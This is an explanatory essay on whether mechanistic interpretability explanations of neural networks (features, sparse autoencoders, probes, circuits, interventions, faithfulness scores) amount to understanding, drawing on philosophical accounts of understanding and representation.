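# When explanations of neural network internals count as understanding

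## What explanations of a network's internals are, and what understanding requires

Interpretability research in artificial intelligence tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the parts of the network responsible and how they interact. Its researchers have published explanations of how language models add numbers, name state capitals and suggest diagnoses. Whether such an explanation provides understanding is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one, because philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond knowing facts and giving right answers.

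### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers representing, for example, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and transforms them into output numbers through successive stages called layers. Its smallest working unit is usually the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes the sum 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With this function, the neuron outputs 2 for these inputs and 0 for the inputs 3 and 8. The output is called the neuron's activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per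 number.

Engineers write a network's layout and training procedure, sometimes in fewer than a hundred lines of code, but they do not write its weights. Training typically starts from random weights, which a program then adjusts repeatedly to reduce the errors on a set of examples. For a large language model, the basic task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that knowing this objective tells us little about how a model meets it. A model could lower its error by counting which words tend to follow which, by memorising passages, or by forming some internal picture of the things the text is about. The finished network has millions or billions of weights that nobody chose, and finding out how it works takes experiments.

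Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer's attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, combine and enrich the information already in a stream. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares this to a jury whose members change every morning, so that each new panel has only the notes its predecessors left.

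Early work on image networks suggested that single neurons might stand for single properties, such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Many researchers came to doubt that this holds in larger models, and looked for directions in the space of activations instead. A feature is a direction or unit said to stand for one property of the input. In the standard example, Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the model receives a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentions it, in many languages and even indirectly. The direction reaches its strongest activations only for that bridge, which is some evidence that it does not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers use "feature" both for the direction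 inside the network and for the property outside it, and that these raise different questions. Using "feature" only for the direction and "property" for what it stands for is clearer.

A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions. With two dimensions, it could give two features a direction each, at right angles, and later layers could read either one without interference. It could also fit in a third by spacing the directions 120 degrees apart. Switching on the first feature at strength 1 then gives a reading of −0.5 along each of the other two, which a later neuron can discard because it is negative. Switching on the first two together causes more serious interference, since each now reads 0.5 instead of 1. The method works as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call it superposition, and many suspect that large networks rely on it heavily. It would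 explain why a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things.

The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation vector *x* from the first network as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant vector, the *d*'s are directions from a large dictionary, and the *f*'s are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. Training rewards a close match to *x* and penalises the use of many directions at once. Templeton's team found the bridge feature this way, along with millions of others. The results depend partly on the experimenter's choices, since one setting yields a few broad features where another yields many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that a network has one true set of parts. They propose judging a decomposition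 by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which searches without a target, a probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property the researcher has already chosen. In a well-known case, researchers trained a language model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could then recover the state of the board from the model's activations, although the model had never received a board as input.

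A successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. To find that out, researchers carry out an intervention, in which they deliberately change an internal state and see how the output changes. Templeton's team forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model, asked about its physical form, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the part may still have been in use, because other parts can compensate for its loss. When the small language model GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain attention heads copy "Mary" into the prediction, and if researchers suppress one of them, backup heads in later layers compensate.

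A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out one task. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced how the model arrived at "Austin". Features related to Dallas activate features related to Texas, and these combine with features that favour naming a capital. The circuit also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so it is not a single chain.

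The same group studied a medical prompt about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model first suggested visual disturbances. These are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The researchers found features for preeclampsia active on the path to the answer. When they inhibited these features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which points to the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts. The intervention is good evidence that the preeclampsia features contributed to this answer. By itself, it covers one type of diagnosis in one type of case, and Queloz and Beckmann don't claim that it shows more.

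Accumulating findings of this sort does not by itself produce an explanation. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which society needs to know for purposes such as safety. They recommend a kind of explanation that philosophers of science know from biology. It identifies a mechanism, meaning a set of parts and activities organised to produce the phenomenon. A list of features gives at most the parts, without their activities or organisation.

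### Whose understanding?

The Dallas result raises two questions. The first is whether the researchers who traced the route now understand how the model arrives at "Austin" (understanding *of* the model). The second is whether the route through Texas means that the model understands something about American geography (understanding *by* the model).

To keep these questions apart, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose that any claim about understanding should take the form "S understands T", with both the system S and the target T specified. They focus on cases where S is a machine, but they also apply the scheme to people who study machines. In the first question about Dallas, S is a group of researchers and T is a network. In the second, S is the network and T is geography. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, distinguishes a further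 question, whether scientists can come to understand something, such as the weather, by using a network that predicts it. Beisbart argues that they typically cannot do so from its predictions alone, because the network would have to contain an explanation of the weather, and the scientists typically do not know whether it does.

Success on one question guarantees nothing about the other. A pair of imaginary systems that Chen and colleagues use makes this easy to see. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for particular times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

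*d* = ½ *g t*²

where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On a certain test LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction and the recorded observations do not. Anyone who has opened up LOOK-UP understands it completely. Few people would say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects.

But some would, and Chen and colleagues invent two scientists to show why. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the test at least partly constitutes understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher for its internal structure. They agree on every fact about the two systems but rank them differently because they assume different accounts of understanding.

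On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as representations or algorithms. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do. The relevant ability may include more than the test covers, so these accounts do not automatically favour LOOK-UP. Suppose the table has entries for whole seconds only. When asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. A defender of an ability-based account who cares about new cases therefore agrees with Dr Decode, but for a different reason.

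Each family of accounts has a weakness that the other repairs. Having the right internals is not enough if they don't affect behaviour. People would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if that person regularly misapplied it, even if a scan showed the law somehow encoded in their brain. Abilities always extend beyond the finite set of performances anyone has observed, and examining internals is one way to justify inferring an ability from those performances. Grzankowski, in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, makes this second point against researchers who judged GPT-4 from its behaviour alone. Explanations of internals bear most directly on model-based accounts, but the gravitation example shows that even these accounts need more than an inventory of representations. The representations must also help produce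 the output, which is what interventions test.

Chen and colleagues also list two requirements that some philosophers would add: a suitable causal history connecting the system to its target, and conscious experience. Current interpretability methods provide little evidence about either, so someone who insists on them can accept every result about a network's internals and still deny that it understands.

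### What philosophers ask for

Understanding requires grasping how things are connected, while knowledge can be of a single fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing next to nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping explanatory and conceptual connections between items of information, and Stephen Grimm describes it as seeing how the parts of something relate to each other. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) illustrates the idea with a car. A novice driver knows the rule to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid keeps the engine from overheating and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, and can therefore work out which repair will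 help.

"Grasping" is a metaphor, which James Woodward interprets as the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Alison Hills gives a more detailed account, in which understanding why *p* is the case requires a correct belief that *q* explains *p*, together with six abilities that Beisbart sets out in full. The person can follow someone else's explanation of *p*, explain *p* in their own words, infer *p* from *q*, and give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*. They can also infer the corresponding *p′* from a slightly different *q′*, and supply *q′* when given *p′*.

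The last two abilities are the demanding ones. Let *p* be the fact that the model says "Austin", and *q* the route through Texas. A researcher who can only repeat that explanation has the first ability and perhaps the second. One who understands should also expect that replacing the active Texas features with California ones would push the answer towards "Sacramento". Told that the model had said "Sacramento" in reply to a question about Oakland, the same researcher should look for California features in between. (The shortcut from Dallas to Austin makes both inferences less than certain.)

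Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, objects to assessing single propositions. If cognitive success is knowledge, Elgin argues, then each proposition has to be justified, and justification has to run in a line from one to the next. Elgin instead assesses a whole body of information. In the later book *True Enough* (2017), Elgin says that a person who understands a topic has a systematically linked body of information about it that is grounded in fact and responsive to reasons. This information can be grounded in fact without being true in every detail, and Elgin holds that some idealisations help because they depart from the truth. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, notes this claim but sets it aside, and it remains in dispute.

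### The four criteria

The first criterion is accuracy, which comes from Elgin's phrase "grounded in fact". Beisbart, drawing on several rival accounts, also requires an explanation to meet some standard of correctness, at least in central respects. Accuracy means something different under each of the two questions. An explanation of a network is accurate if it matches what the network computes, and researchers call the measured degree of this match faithfulness. The network's internal states are accurate if they match the subject they are about. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) claim both kinds of accuracy for their method. They use "faithful" when intervening on a neuron changes the output as the explanation predicts, and "correct" when the structure of the model's reasons matches that of the data source.

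The second criterion, reason-basing, comes from "responsive to reasons". Epistemologists speak of a basing relation between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it. A pupil may get arithmetic problems right by adding whenever the text contains the word "more". Good grounds for the answer exist, and the pupil might even be able to recite them, but the answer rests instead on a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives right answers on some inputs without capturing the general principle. The same mismatch can occur in language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) distinguishes explanations that are internally consistent from explanations whose stated cause matches what observably changes, and argues that a model's outputs can have either property without the other. An explanation of a network therefore has to cite the grounds the network used, even if other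 grounds would have been better. This criterion has the least support among theorists of understanding. Beisbart finds that few of them state a condition about justification, and Hills explicitly denies that one must *know* that *q* explains *p* to understand why *p*.

Woodward's what-if questions and Hills's neighbouring cases both suggest that understanding should be robust. When someone succeeds in routine conditions but fails erratically outside them, people take this brittleness as a sign that the person never understood. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer have drawn the same inference about AI systems. With an explanation of a network, more than the input can vary. A circuit found with one method might disappear under another, or be missing from a second network trained the same way from different random starting weights.

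That leaves "systematically linked", the source of orderliness. Kvanvig and Grimm require connections between items of information. Philosophers who tie explanation to unification, such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, ask in addition that a few principles cover many cases. By that standard Newton's laws of motion give a deeper model of the planets than Kepler's laws do, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. (A related tradition identifies understanding with compression.)

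| Criterion | Understanding of the model | Understanding by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation matches what the network computes. | The network's internal states match the subject they are about. |
| Reason-basing | The explanation cites the grounds that in fact produced the output. | The grounds that justify the output are the ones that produce it. |
| Robustness | The explanation still holds when inputs, methods or training runs change. | The mechanism still works when inputs or training runs change. |
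| Orderliness | A few connected principles in the explanation cover many cases. | A few connected principles in the network's own organisation cover many cases. |

LOOK-UP shows how much the columns can differ from each other, and the rows too. People's understanding of LOOK-UP does well on all four counts. The explanation "it returns the entry stored for that time" is accurate, names the real grounds of every answer, holds for any input in the table, and consists of a single rule. LOOK-UP's own grasp of falling objects does well on only the first two. Its entries are accurate, arguably more so than EQUATION's results, and each answer rests on an observation of the thing in question. But it has no answer for a time outside the table, and it needs as many entries as there are cases.

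Philosophers usually state these conditions separately, and no published work appears to set out all four for both questions. Queloz and Beckmann's polyphonic conception, which concerns understanding by the model, comes closest. They ask whether a network contains circuitry that preserves the relevant structure of the domain (presence), whether the case at hand activates that circuitry (recruitment), whether it is correctly applied and governs the output (control), and over what range of cases all this holds (scope). Presence corresponds roughly to accuracy, recruitment and control together to reason-basing, and scope to robustness. They do not list orderliness separately. In their view, more general circuitry adds to the depth of a model's understanding, but several overlapping mechanisms, some of them crude heuristics, may together amount to understanding.

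Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also treats orderliness differently from the rest. Freeborn's conditions for understanding are an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and its target, and reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions, but that their understanding is "fractured" and only weakly unifying. If that is right, a network can understand its subject and still fall well short of the scientific ideal. A poor result on orderliness should then lower the degree of understanding one ascribes to the network, but should not by itself decide whether the network understands.

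## How to state the claim so that it can be tested

To judge an explanation by the four criteria, readers need to know exactly what it claims, but published claims are often looser than the experiments behind them. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's 2024 post for general readers, says that a "specific combination of neurons" in Claude activates when the model meets a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. This leaves open three questions that each need a different test: whether every mention activates the combination, whether other things do too, and whether the model needs it to answer questions about the bridge.

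### What to write down first

A testable claim specifies the model, the behaviour, the range of inputs, the level of description and the kind of claim it is. The model should be a particular trained network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, specifies the fine-tuned version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, released on 4 March 2024. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from the general class it belongs to, the same system with access to tools or the internet, and the combination of a system and the person prompting it. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

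The claim should cover only the behaviour and inputs that the experiment tested. The preeclampsia intervention, for instance, supports a claim about one patient's case, but not about how the model diagnoses the disorder in general.

The level of description matters because several accounts of the same network can be true. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of the algorithm. EQUATION's goal is to predict how far an object falls, its algorithm is to square the time and multiply by ½*g*, and its implementation is whatever the chip does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already know a neural network's implementation almost completely, down to each matrix multiplication. Researchers usually don't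 know the algorithm. The paper also cites Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

For claims about understanding by the model, Chen and colleagues offer a five-step guide:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify the target.
3. Choose a notion of understanding, based on internals, abilities or both, with any requirements about history or conscious experience.
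4. Check that the evidence fits that notion and is broad enough for the claim, and narrow the system or the target if it is not.
5. State the claim.

Step 4 takes the most work. Chen and colleagues mention a model trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, even though its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets. This evidence supports a claim about the routes, but not one about the city's layout.

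### Three claims of rising strength

The kind of claim is the item that people most often leave vague. Researchers could make three claims about the Othello model, each stronger than the one before:

1. A probe can read the state of the board off the model's activations.
2. The model uses this information to predict legal moves.
3. The model finds legal moves by a particular algorithm, for example by checking whether a line of the opponent's discs runs from an empty square to one of the player's own.

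A probe that works on new games is enough for claim 1. Claim 2 needs an intervention. If researchers alter the board state in the activations, the predicted moves should change to ones that are legal on the altered board. Claim 3 needs evidence about the steps between the board state and the predicted moves. If the model checks lines, its activations should at some stage contain the result of each check, and altering one result should add or remove the corresponding move.

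*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses neuroscience to show how wide the gaps between such claims can be. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it, so some parts apparently contain the information without contributing to the judgement.

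Nor does an intervention that changes behaviour reveal what the altered part does. When experimenters briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. Birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits further downstream, so the breakdown tells the experimenters less about the region's own job than it seems to. (The backup heads in GPT-2 cause the opposite problem, by hiding a real contribution.)

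Even a complete list of parts and their jobs would omit how the jobs depend on each other. While a mouse prepares a movement, a motor region is active in both halves of its brain. If experimenters briefly silence the region in one half, its activity recovers quickly, but if they silence it in both, the activity doesn't recover before the mouse has to move. Either half seems able to maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by studying one half alone.

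Hu and colleagues draw five principles from cases like these, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Researchers should first ask how far a result depends on the method that produced it. They should treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies. They should then find out whether the network uses the information, what job each part does, how the jobs fit together, and what stays the same across inputs and training runs. The last of these findings may lead them to revise their choice of neurons, features or circuits, since different components sometimes carry out the same algorithm. The principles are a good guide to which question a result answers, but they don't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough.

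### What makes an explanation mechanistic

The third claim about Othello is a mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that such an explanation is valid only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An explanation of the answer based on that chain doesn't meet the condition, because it explains a larger system that includes the prompt and the procedure for choosing tokens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the condition has a drawback. People deal with whole systems, and when a system calls tools or runs several models, explaining one network may explain little of what the system does.

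An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes, but it isn't an ontic explanation because there is no aether. This condition is harder to apply to a sparse autoencoder's features. They are real in the sense that anyone can compute their directions, but they are only one possible decomposition of the network's activations, and further tests are needed to show that the network itself uses these features.

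A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every step from cause to effect. "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" is true but leaves out the steps. A causal-mechanistic explanation would be that heating makes the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average. A correlation doesn't meet this standard either. Reports of shark attacks might predict high ice cream sales, but only because hot weather raises both. A successful probe, taken alone, is correlational evidence.

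Some possible result must count against the explanation. Suppose someone claims that an attention head supplies the name "Mary" unless another head compensates, but gives no way to detect compensation. If ablating the head changes the output, that confirms the claim, but if the output stays the same, the claim's defender can say that another head compensated. The claim becomes falsifiable once its defender identifies the backup heads in advance and predicts what will happen when researchers ablate them all together.

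An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false, because the conditions determine only what kind of explanation it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately consider the virtues that make one valid explanation better than another.

### When an internal state represents something

Calling a direction "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" suggests that it represents the bridge, which requires more than correlation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. For someone navigating by the map, it represents the streets but not the ink, because nothing they do with it relates to the ink.

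Yetman gives four conditions under which a state *R* of a system represents a property *z*. First, *R* carries information about *z*. In mathematical terms, their mutual information is greater than zero:

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*) > 0

*H*(*R*) measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the possible values of *R*, and *H*(*R* | *z*) measures how much of that spread remains, on average, once *z* is known. Second, the system can exploit the information, meaning its behaviour towards *z* can depend on *R* in a way that fits what *R* is about. This excludes uses such as soaking up spilled milk with the map. Third, exploiting the information enables behaviour towards *z* that withstands small changes in conditions. Fourth, *R* plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

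A state can represent something even if the behaviour it guides fails. A traveller who holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto. Yetman argues that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but does not claim that each is necessary, so a state that fails one might still be a representation. Jacqueline Harding adds that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting, so if researchers insert the state where the property is absent, the network should become more likely to treat the property as present.

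Belief is more demanding. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a state that marks sentences as true or false is enough like a belief to deserve the name. They propose four requirements, which a state can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the verdicts are consistent with each other, and they survive rephrasing and the combination of sentences with "and" or "not".
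- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

A probe's accuracy is not enough by itself to show that it detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two relevant directions in language models, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated.

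### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found their feature with an autoencoder of about 34 million features, trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The evidence that the feature's name fits comes from tests of specificity, sensitivity and causal effect.

A feature is specific if the property it is said to represent is present whenever the feature is active. To test this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects that the median text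 that activates the feature at all is rated "irrelevant", and compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity with little loss. This is a reasonable defence of the feature's usefulness, but the name still needs the qualification "when strongly active".

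Conversely, a feature is sensitive if it is active whenever the property is present. The team found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, they tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek. On every sentence, it had a higher average activation than any other feature. But these sentences name the bridge, so they give little evidence about whether the feature responds to indirect descriptions.

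Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran a larger-scale test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had language models write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to respond, although human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider, in all seven types tested. The bridge feature comes from the widest of Anthropic's three autoencoders, so a Wikipedia check is weak evidence that it activates at every mention of the bridge.

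The causal evidence is that intervening on the feature made the model describe itself as the bridge in a conversation where the feature would normally be inactive. Later layers evidently use the direction to represent the bridge. The result also meets Harding's requirement, since the model acted as if the bridge were relevant when it was not. The intervention does not show that the model relies on this feature when someone asks about the bridge.

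The same paper has better evidence that the model relies on a feature that responds to errors in code. When the team set that feature to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. The equivalent test for the bridge feature would be to suppress it, ask the model to name the orange bridge in San Francisco, and see whether it can still answer.

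The tests described so far support this version of the claim:

A sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (version 3.0), has a feature whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each language tried. Setting it to ten times its maximum activation makes the model bring up the bridge in conversations about other things.

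Beckmann and Queloz go further, describing the feature as a lever that the system "actively exploits" and concluding that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. By Yetman's conditions, the tests show that the feature carries information about the bridge and that the model *can* exploit it, but not yet that the feature enables the model's ordinary competence with the bridge or plays a causal role in it. Beckmann and Queloz may well be right, since it would be odd for training to produce a direction that later layers can read but never use. The suppression test would help to settle whether the model ordinarily relies on the feature.

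### The objection from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside a model can establish whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions. They consider current methods "too fragile" for this unless they are grounded in observations of behaviour in many contexts.

Believing something is different from merely accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that the client is innocent, and plan the case on that basis, without believing it. Both states guide action, can apply to many subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so an acceptance could pass many of the tests for a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes, while acceptances do change with the stakes. A probe trained on a list of true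 and false sentences can't detect this difference, because the list doesn't vary the stakes.

Friedman and Duede also argue that researchers learn which mechanisms to look for by studying behaviour. For example, some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Biologists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produce narrow signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

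The objection succeeds against anyone who infers a belief from one probe on one set of sentences. But behaviour alone can also fail to show whether a model has a belief. Friedman and Duede cite an experiment in which Geng and colleagues had language models debate or read about topics such as a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards the models reported different opinions and made different choices, for instance between disposable and reusable utensils. The models may have changed their beliefs, or they may have accepted a position for the rest of the conversation. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that one can state the result without mentioning genuine beliefs. The result is therefore useful for predicting what a model will do, but it does not show whether the model's beliefs changed. LOOK-UP and EQUATION are a simpler case of the same problem, because they can give identical answers by different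 means when friction is negligible and the times are stored in the table.

The best reply is to combine behavioural and internal evidence. Researchers can vary the stakes and the evidence given to the model, as Friedman and Duede recommend, while recording and altering the internal state. If the state changes with the evidence but not with the stakes, and still drives the answers, it is hard to dismiss as mere acceptance. Their position allows this, since they grant that internal methods can produce important results and ask for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. An intervention can be as severe as a behavioural test if the researchers commit beforehand to what should change and what should not.

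## How to test whether the explanation is accurate

Tests of an explanation's accuracy range from reading information off a network's activations to proving theorems about its weights. A stronger test rules out more ways of being wrong, but it also needs a more exact explanation to begin with. Nearly all of these tests concern understanding of the model, so an explanation that passes them may still describe a crude heuristic. (Probes are a partial exception. A probe that reads the Othello board off the activations compares an internal state with a fact about the game, so it also bears on whether the model's states match their subject.)

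### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, using the activations only to identify each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to detect this. Researchers give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned labels that were made up after its training, so any success is due to the probe. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and the random labels with 90%, while a simpler probe gets 93% and 60%. The simpler probe provides better evidence despite its lower accuracy on parts of speech, because memorising cannot easily explain a gap of 33 points. Even so, its result shows only that the activations contain information about parts of speech.

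An ablation shows whether a part of the network affects the output, but the result depends on what the researcher puts in the part's place. Later parts may rely on its average activation, so replacing it with zero can disrupt them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeros gave noisy results, and they inserted the average over a set of similar sentences instead. This removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name an attention head copies, but preserves what they share, such as the fact that the head copies a name. An ablation doesn't show what information the part carried, and it can miss a real contribution if backup parts compensate.

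Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with the activation that part had on a different input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one part. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that part's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. But patching a whole layer transfers all the information in its activation, so the result doesn't show whether information about the city, the country or the landmark itself changed the answer.

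An interchange intervention tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers replace one of the network's internal states with the corresponding state from a run on another input, then check whether the output matches what they predicted from the algorithm beforehand. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them and storing the subtotal in a certain state. Researchers run the network on 4 + 5 + 6, copy the state thought to hold the subtotal 9, and insert it while the network processes 1 + 2 + 3. If the claim is correct, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

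In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a swap of this kind in the Dallas example. They inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps needed a stronger intervention when the inserted features represented something other than a US state. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, but it doesn't show how much the direct path from Dallas to Austin normally contributes.

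Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. Researchers first write down which information each part of the network is supposed to use. They then replace each activation with one from another input that, according to the explanation, should make no difference at that point. If an attention head supposedly uses only the position of a repeated name, its activation can come from any sentence with a repeated name in that position, whatever the name is. A large drop in performance refutes the explanation. A small drop is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because an explanation in which every detail is relevant permits no replacements and passes automatically, and because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

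These tests all rely on samples of inputs, while a compact proof covers every input. A network that reads four symbols from an alphabet of 64 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them would prove how accurate it is, but would require no understanding. A compact proof uses the explanation to handle many inputs in one step, and derives a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, so a poor explanation leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee. Jason Gross and colleagues developed the method in 2024 on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the method promising because it takes many virtues of an explanation into account, and it can help to decide between rival explanations of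 the same network. However, the worst-case assumptions accumulate from layer to layer, which makes the method difficult to apply to large networks.

### A score for faithfulness

Most published circuits come with a faithfulness score instead of a proof. A common definition is

faithfulness = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

where *F*(*M*) is the full model's score on the task, *F*(*C*) is the score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and *F*(∅) is the score when they ablate everything. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone 2.9 and the ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of what the full model achieves beyond the ablated one.

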